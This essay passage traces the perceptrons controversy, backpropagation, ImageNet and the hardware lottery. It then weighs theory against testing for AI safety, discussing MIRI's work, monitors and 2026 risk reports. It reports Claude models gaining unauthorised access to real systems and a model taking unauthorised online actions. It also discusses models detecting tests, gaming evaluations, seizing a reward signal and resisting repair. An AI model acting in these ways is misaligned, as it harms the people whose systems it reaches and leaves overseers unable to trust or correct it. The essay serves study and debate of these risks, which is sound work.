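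In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the dispute over neural networks closed because symbolic AI had become an established field, with its own authorities and its own way of allocating money, and that this led people to read the theorems about perceptrons as proof that neural networks had no future. Specialists could still read the theorems in several ways. Olazaran sees further evidence for this explanation in the 1980s, when neural networks revived and people rewrote the official history.

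In his earlier thesis, Olazaran makes the stronger claim that one side's technical superiority is a result of the closing of a controversy and therefore can't be its cause. That goes too far, because nobody in the debate could train a deep network reliably in 1969, and more sympathetic funding alone would not have changed that. But he is right that people concluded more than Minsky and Papert had proved, and money and prestige plausibly explain why.

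The closing of the dispute also affected what later looked like evidence. Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 that symbolic AI had no comparably specific rival, and they counted this in its favour. Olazaran notes that the rival had collapsed only a few years earlier. If it collapsed partly for lack of money, its absence was weaker evidence for symbolic AI than Newell and Simon supposed.

### Training deeper networks

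To train a deep network, an engineer has to know how changing a weight in an early layer would affect the error at the end. Take the smallest possible case, in which an input $x$ feeds one hidden unit $h$, and the hidden unit feeds the output $y$:

$$h = s(wx), \qquad y = s(vh).$$

Here $w$ and $v$ are weights, and $s$ is the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. If $E$ is the error, the effect of a small change in $w$ is a product of the effects at each stage:

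$$\frac{dE}{dw} = \frac{dE}{dy} \times s'(vh)\,v \times s'(wx)\,x,$$

where $s'$ is the slope of $s$. Rosenblatt's units jumped straight from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Everywhere else the slope was zero, which makes the whole product zero, so the formula gives no hint about which way to move $w$. If the engineer replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, the slope is no longer zero and the formula becomes useful. A computer can work out the effects for every weight in the network by starting from the output and going backwards, a method known as back-propagation.

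Several people found backpropagation independently. Cardon and colleagues list Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and Yann LeCun in 1985. It attracted wide attention only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with hidden layers could learn functions that a single layer can't represent. A network called NETtalk then learned to read text aloud, and in 1989 LeCun trained one to read handwritten postcodes, which led to machines that checked the amounts on bank cheques.

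Minsky and Papert had suggested that someone might find a powerful theorem guaranteeing that deeper networks would learn, but nobody did. Back-propagation reduces a network's error in small steps, and it can get stuck where no small step helps, even though a lower error is possible. Engineers found that it often worked anyway.

The missing guarantee hurt neural networks again in the 1990s. The support-vector machine, a rival method introduced in 1992, has a convex training problem, which means that any local minimum is also the global minimum. It also did very well on the small datasets of the time. One researcher told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers rejected neural network papers by saying "they're not convex!" Another remembered that when LeCun visited his laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him. From 1995 to 2007, a small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept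 working on neural networks, with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. In 2007, after a leading conference turned down their papers, they organised their own meeting at a nearby hotel, where LeCun gave a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

Prejudice was only part of the sceptics' reason for doubt. The researcher who told the story about lunch also said that LeCun's ten-layer network worked no better than the previous one. LeCun used to reply that there wasn't enough data, which must have sounded like an excuse at the time.

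### ImageNet

LeCun's explanation got a proper test in 2012, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had started. Each entrant's program trained on 1.2 million pictures from 1,000 categories and then labelled pictures it had not seen. It could make five guesses about each picture, and it made an error if none was correct.

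The best error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network that got 15.3%, while the runner-up got 26.2%. They had trained it for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues how Krizhevsky announced the result to a packed room. Specialists objected that such a method couldn't work and asked about properties of the network that Krizhevsky, who was new to their field, had apparently never considered. LeCun stood up at the back to answer for him. When Li asked whether these networks were fundamentally different from the ones LeCun had invented in the 1980s, LeCun said they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, since researchers had improved the networks in many ways, but the biggest changes were in the data and the machines.

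Neural networks had done well on tests before without converting many people. They worked on a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, but so did support-vector machines. ImageNet was much larger, so it could test LeCun's claim that networks would pull ahead with more data. Vision researchers couldn't complain about the test, because they had been competing on it for three years. The other leading entries were so close together that nobody could put the winning network's 11-point lead down to luck. The winners knew little about vision, so it was hard to credit their success to the expert knowledge that everyone else had spent years building into their programs.

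Some of the losers wanted accuracy but also wanted to understand why each step of a program was there, which the winning network did not let them do. Cardon and colleagues write that supporters of neural networks had brought in "a new referee", the quality of a system's predictions on messy, real data. Computer vision researchers could easily accept this standard because the contest already ranked programs by their errors. Researchers who disagree about AGI have no test that is as widely accepted.

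### The hardware lottery

If the networks of 2012 closely resembled those of the 1980s, then much of the earlier failure was due to the computers of the time. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

An ordinary processor is good at long sequences of varied instructions, but it has to fetch its data from memory through a narrow channel. A neural network requires huge numbers of multiplications and additions that can all happen at once. Graphics chips are suited to this because drawing a video game requires the same kind of calculation. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job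 with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Software also mattered. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. Hooker argues that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the tools people already had.

Failure is weak evidence against an approach when the available hardware would probably have made even a good one fail. Suppose someone in 1970 thought there was a 50% chance that deep networks were a good approach. If a good approach had only a 1% chance of succeeding on the computers of the day, and a bad one had none, then seeing deep networks fail should have lowered that 50% to about 49.7%. Researchers who gave up on deep networks because of their results alone treated almost uninformative results as decisive.

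It may still have been sensible to stop building neural networks. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the perceptron controversy* argues that they could not have taken off 20 years earlier, whatever Minsky had said, because the chips would have cost too much. If so, the dispute did less harm than people think. But more researchers could have worked on the theory in the meantime, and discovering back-propagation didn't require a fast computer.

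Anyone with a failed idea could blame the hardware, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. One partial check is whether its supporters said beforehand what kind of machine they needed. Supporters of neural networks argued in the early 1980s that their approach needed massive parallelism, long before anyone trained a network on a graphics chip.

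Bad luck with hardware is a less plausible explanation for symbolic AI's setbacks than for those of newer approaches. The processors that suit symbolic AI never went away, and they are enormously faster than they were. In the 1980s it also had its own specialised computers, LISP machines, until cheap personal computers destroyed the market for them. Among newer approaches, Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard neural networks. She adds that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. A manufacturer won't spend that on an approach that has no customers, but the approach may need the chip to attract them.

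### When to abandon a programme

Lakatos called a research programme degenerating if its revisions only explained away failures and predicted no new facts. By that standard, neural network research would have counted as degenerating in 1975. Rosenblatt's perceptrons had not learned to translate speech. His supporters had answered the theorems by appealing to deeper networks, but they had no striking predictions about those networks. A few people, such as Stephen Grossberg, kept developing the theory, but they worked more or less alone. Yet in 1974 Werbos had already described the method that would later rescue the programme.

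How one judges symbolic AI today depends on what one counts as part of the programme. As a plan to reach general intelligence by writing knowledge down, it appears to be degenerating. Cyc's builders have kept adding facts, and the market for expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) collapsed in the late 1980s. But symbolic methods are doing well elsewhere. Engineers rely on logic solvers to check that chips and software behave correctly, and researchers now use such methods to test how easily small changes to an input can fool a neural network.

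Marcus's version, in which networks need symbolic components, is the hardest to judge. He recommended hybrids before they became common, and some have succeeded, so he can claim a successful prediction. But he expected the symbolic component to do the reasoning, and language models later reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary prose. To keep his programme progressive, he would have to correctly predict a task that networks will keep failing without a symbolic component.

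The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test is useless without a time limit. A programme that looks degenerating may still recover, so without a limit the test never gives its supporters grounds to stop. But any limit would be arbitrary, because the programme might recover the year after it expired. Neural networks illustrate the problem. They were revived in 1986, 17 years after *Perceptrons*, and their success on ImageNet came 43 years after it. A ten-year limit would have ended the work before either.

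Lakatos accepted that there was no time limit. He replied that his test evaluates a programme's record and doesn't tell anyone what to do next. Scientists may rationally stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admit that its record is poor and that sticking with it is risky. Lakatos thought this gave stubborn scientists less freedom than it seemed to, because journals could refuse to publish their papers and foundations could refuse to fund them.

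His reply defends the scientist's rationality but sacrifices the programme. Between 1995 and 2007, journals and funders treated neural networks much as he recommended, and the approach survived largely because one Canadian institute funded it anyway. Feyerabend's objection therefore applies to funders as much as to scientists, since funders also have to decide when to give up on a programme and have no better way of knowing when that is.

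### What researchers expect

People who can't wait for results often ask experts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and received answers from 475 people (AAAI, 2025). About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

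The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of surveyed researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The headline goes further than the survey question, which was only about scaling what already existed. A researcher who expected language models to become AGI after one more good idea could still answer "unlikely". Respondents also had to decide for themselves what AGI meant and which approaches were current. Language models with extra reinforcement learning, for instance, were only a few months old when the survey went out.

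The respondents were more sympathetic to symbolic AI than its recent record might suggest. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. AAAI says that slightly over 55% of respondents took that part of the survey, so about 160 people held this view. Respondents chose to take part, and the society's members have long included many specialists in logic and planning, so a random sample of AI researchers might have answered differently.

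Since March 2025, language models have won Olympiad gold medals, an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and GPT-6.2 Astra has achieved a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. These results don't prove the 76% wrong, since people still disagree about whether any system is an AGI, but they should affect some of the reasons for doubt. The AAAI panel had said that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, and lacked anything like a person's memory of past events. The new results give good grounds to reconsider doubts about planning or difficult reasoning, but much less reason to reconsider doubts about continuous learning.

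The history of neural networks suggests that the percentage of experts who doubt an approach should not be given much weight. A survey in 1975 or 2005 would probably have found a large majority against neural networks. Experts know more than outsiders about why current systems fail, but their confidence in an approach also reflects what their colleagues work on and what they can get published. The ImageNet result at least shows that a clear enough success can change their minds quickly.

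### Who pays for the test

Funding affects the evidence for an approach as well as opinions about it. A well-funded approach gets better computers, more engineers and more attempts, so it produces more results, which bring in more money. The lack of results from a poorly funded approach then looks like a reason not to fund it. AAAI notes that researchers are increasingly moving to companies because companies have the hardware. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to improve the networks they already sell than to find out whether something quite different would work.

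More money would not necessarily have saved Rosenblatt's perceptron research. Marshall Yovits, who had funded it for the Navy, later thought that a large machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. Denicoff said it was "too easy an answer" to assume that Rosenblatt would have made more progress with a bigger budget. He had heard too many scientists say they needed just one more year or one more million dollars.

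Small grants kept neural network research going through the 1990s at little cost, so when the data and the chips arrived, there were people who knew how to use them. But small grants couldn't show what networks would do at scale, because the networks' advantage only became clear when they were trained on a million pictures. A funder who wants to compare approaches fairly could pay to test each one at several sizes and see which improves fastest. That would be a better guide than today's scores, though it would still miss an approach that needs a kind of machine nobody has built.

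## Whether safety can wait for results

Researchers who wrongly gave up on neural networks in 1969 could change their minds 17 years later, having lost mostly time. Some safety researchers think a mistake about AGI could be permanent. A powerful system with the wrong goal might do damage that nobody could undo, so people could find out which approach builds AGI and learn too late that it isn't safe.

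### The rocket and the cannonball

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, spent years on mathematical theory meant to prevent such a mistake. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the work in a 2018 dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. The dialogue is set in a world that has aeroplanes and rocket engineers but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the craft at it and steering. Beth, a mathematician, is fairly sure that this won't work, though she can't say what path would.

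Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon. Beth knows that, but she worries that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find it easy.

With Newton's physics, the solution takes a few lines. Ignore the air, and let $g$ be the acceleration due to gravity and $R$ the Earth's radius. In a short time $t$, the ball falls $gt^2/2$. It also travels a distance $vt$, over which the Earth's surface curves away by about $(vt)^2/2R$. The ball stays at the same height if these are equal:

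$$\frac{gt^2}{2} = \frac{(vt)^2}{2R}, \qquad v = \sqrt{gR} \approx 7{,}900\ \text{metres per second}.$$

No cannon can fire that fast, but the answer contains an idea missing from Beth's world, that something can keep falling and never land. The same idea explains why the Moon stays up, and building better steering fins would not have led anyone to it.

MIRI's own problems were just as remote from working machines. The cannonball stands for a problem about "tiling agents", which asks how an agent could design a successor and have good reason to trust it. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe, and it wants a successor that follows the same rule. It needs to know that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way:

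$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi,$$

where $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$". So $T$ can vouch for its own proofs of a claim only if it already proves the claim. The agent would have to check every future action itself, which defeats the purpose of having a successor, or give the successor a weaker system. Researchers found partial ways round this. They didn't expect a real AI to get stuck on Löb's theorem, but they thought it was a bad sign that nobody could describe justified trust even for an idealised agent.

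MIRI's earlier essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* separates this kind of work from keeping the rocket in one piece and from choosing a landing site. It also proposes a benchmark. If we could program a computer with unlimited computing power to reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, much of the research would be complete. AIXI, which also ignores limits on computing power, doesn't meet this benchmark because it maximises the reward it receives, and it could get more reward by seizing control of the reward signal than by making diamonds.

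Beth also wants mathematics because someone with a vague design can answer every objection with "Oh, my rocket won't do that", whereas a precise model, however simplified, lets a critic point to the step that fails. That is a good argument for formal work in any field. But engineers can succeed without a rigorous argument, as James Watt did when he built excellent engines without thermodynamics. Beth says that a plan without such an argument has roughly no chance of working, and so has to explain why Moon rockets are different.

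### Why there might be no second attempt

The dialogue only hints at that reason. Beth suspects that steering fins stop working at great heights, so a pilot who starts on a bad course can't correct it. Yudkowsky was more direct in a talk summarised in *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?*. He expects running an algorithm "at a smarter-than-human level" to break things that held up in weaker systems, much as a launch puts stresses on a rocket that it doesn't face on the ground. He has also compared an advanced AI to a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. An AI with the wrong goal and more capability than its developers would also have a reason to resist repair, since repair would make it less likely to achieve that goal.

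Watt could measure the steam in a model engine, change the design and try again. AI developers can do the same while their systems are too weak to cause a disaster. Yudkowsky worries about the first system that could cause one, because it will operate under conditions that no earlier test could safely reproduce.

Tests are also a poor way to show that something never happens. Suppose a model goes through $n$ independent tests without misbehaving. If its true rate of misbehaviour is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$, which stays above 5% as long as

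$$p < \frac{3}{n}, \text{ approximately.}$$

A model that passes 10,000 tests without misbehaving could still misbehave in 3 of every 10,000 tasks. At that rate, a model that carried out ten million tasks a day would misbehave 3,000 times a day. Passing more tests would lower the possible rate, but only if the tests resembled real use and the model couldn't tell them apart from it, since a model that could might behave well only during tests.

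Nguyen also thinks that developers can make progress towards general intelligence by measuring and improving performance, but that alignment depends more on clear concepts and scientific understanding. One reason is that alignment requires deciding what a system must not do, and Nguyen expects the trolley dilemmas of moral philosophy to become practical questions. Another reason is that developers need to know whether a system has learned the intended goal or only one that matched it during training. If people reward a chatbot for answers they like, it might learn to help them or to agree with them, and its answers would look the same either way unless a user was wrong.

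So a person can consistently believe both that results will decide who builds AGI and that good results won't show it to be safe. But researchers don't have to understand the systems before building them. Much of what Nguyen asks for is careful experiment, which Recht and Rahimi also wanted, and those experiments require systems to test.

### Wang's objection

Although Pei Wang insists that anyone building AGI should start from a theory of intelligence, he disagreed with MIRI about prioritizing safety research. Muehlhauser (2012), then the head of MIRI under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, published a dialogue in which he asked Wang to support speeding up safety research and slowing down work on capabilities, and Wang said this was wrong.

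He told Muehlhauser that people were very unlikely to learn how to make AGI safe "unless you get a right idea about what AGI is". He couldn't see what safety researchers would work on without some primitive intelligent systems to study. He also thought that nobody could guarantee safety, because a system with limited knowledge and resources will sometimes be wrong, and because a claim about how it will behave in the world is empirical, so no proof can make it certain.

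Muehlhauser replied that some safety work doesn't depend on how anyone builds AGI. For example, nobody knows how to state what people want, whatever kind of machine we build. He accepted that an adaptive system's exact behaviour is unpredictable, but said we can predict a lot from its final goals. If a superintelligent machine's only goal were to finish *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, we could be fairly confident that it would. He also asked whether Wang's call for more research on all related topics would justify making bird flu deadlier to humans. The question was fair, because what we learn from building something dangerous doesn't always justify the risk.

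The two sides disagreed less about guarantees than they seemed to. Beth tells Alfonso that no theorem can make her certain where a real rocket will land. She wants a theorem about a rocket in a vacuum because someone could then add steering jets and have a chance of reaching the target.

Later events favour Wang on what to study. MIRI's theorists worked mainly on idealised agents with explicit goals, whereas the most capable systems of 2026 began as text predictors, and nobody codes an explicit goal into them. Theorems about an agent that acts on proofs are of little use to an engineer training such a system. But language models don't resemble NARS either, so a safety researcher who had accepted Wang's idea of AGI would also have prepared for the wrong kind of system.

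### Whether there is a theory to find

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*. He was sceptical of the attitude named in the title, that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation that applies to everything from cannonballs to planets. Fitness is also a real and useful concept, but it depends on too many details of an organism and its surroundings for a short equation to capture.

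His doubt applies to the most persuasive part of the rocket story. Readers side with Beth because they know that Newton's laws exist and that she will soon need them. Nobody knows whether intelligence has laws like that. AIXI shows that a neat theory is possible for an agent with unlimited computing power, but real agents have to take shortcuts, and the theory of good shortcuts may be as untidy as biology.

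An untidy theory could still help. Biologists can't say which mutation will appear next in a hospital, but they can predict that heavy use of an antibiotic will favour resistant bacteria. A similar theory might help developers predict which training methods tend to produce deceptive models. This would be much less than Beth wanted, and finding it would probably require studying a lot of models.

MIRI did not find the theory it was looking for. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led the institute for years, came to believe that their alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough for MIRI to focus on. In 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders still thought people needed to understand alignment before building superhuman AI, and since nobody understood it, they wanted governments to stop anyone from building such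 AI.

MIRI's failure is weak evidence for Ngo's view. If he was right, MIRI was almost certain to fail, but a handful of people working on a very hard problem would probably have failed even if he was wrong. Suppose failure was 95% likely if no neat theory exists and 80% likely if one does. Someone who thought the two equally probable should now raise the chance that none exists from 50% to about 54%. The failure counts more heavily against MIRI's original plan, which depended on finding the theory before anyone built the machines.

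### Learning from systems that misbehave

The main alternative is to make AI safer as engineers made aeroplanes safer, by studying what goes wrong. AI developers had several such failures to study in the summer of 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. Days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests.

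Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists as causes a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By the end of August, the company had changed some of its practices. Nobody could have found the mistake in the test environment by proving theorems about ideal agents.

However, Anthropic says it had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. It had learned about them from real systems and still hadn't eliminated them. Theorists had also warned for years about machines that do harm while pursuing a narrow goal, though they hadn't predicted which systems would do it, or when.

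People who trust gradual testing sometimes cite the Moon landing. NASA landed astronauts on the Moon at the first attempt in 1969, after robots had landed there and an earlier crew had flown a rehearsal to within about 15 km of the surface. So engineers can get something right the first time if they practise almost every step beforehand. But NASA's engineers could also use Newton's mechanics to work out what would stay the same between Earth orbit and the Moon. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting which lessons from one model will apply to the next.

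Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks the science of losing control of AI lacks settled methods of measurement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls this science "nascent" and says it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or taught it to game the tests. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risks, test them in many ways and publish what they find. Her approach is empirical, but she accepts that the results so far can't support much confidence.

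### What claims of safety rested on in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer argues that its models are safe. It claims that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It lists several limitations, including that models may detect tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which is Beth's worry about the fins.

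Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

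Someone who trusts results can fairly call it important that testing showed the July models probably couldn't cause a catastrophe. Someone who wants theory can reply that this kind of safety lasts only as long as the models' limits do. People don't need to know much about a model's character while it is unable to do serious harm, but they do once it becomes able to. As models improve, their limits become a weaker reason for confidence, and METR found few other reasons.

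The limits may already have been weakening. METR had far more access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then.

Results can at least lower a developer's confidence that its models are safe. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, the company cited the recent incidents when it raised its rating from "very low" to "low"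 for a category that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. It is harder to say what results could justify lowering a rating again as the models get stronger.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, the team said it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate a network's internal activity into text were working better. Anthropic had begun to build monitors on these tools, though the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels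 and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe giving up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for problems on which they can measure their progress.

These decisions count against the expectation that neural networks would be fully explained in time to certify them as safe. They are little evidence about MIRI's theory, which concerned what an ideal agent would do rather than the contents of any particular network.

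Lindsey's reasons also lend the other side some support. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. If behaviour were enough to judge a model by, Anthropic would have less need for tools for examining its internals.

A monitor can be useful without explaining the whole network, just as a smoke alarm can work without a theory of combustion. But manufacturers test smoke alarms on real fires. Developers can train a model to misbehave and check whether the monitor detects it, but they also need to know whether a model that had picked up a bad goal by accident would look the same inside.
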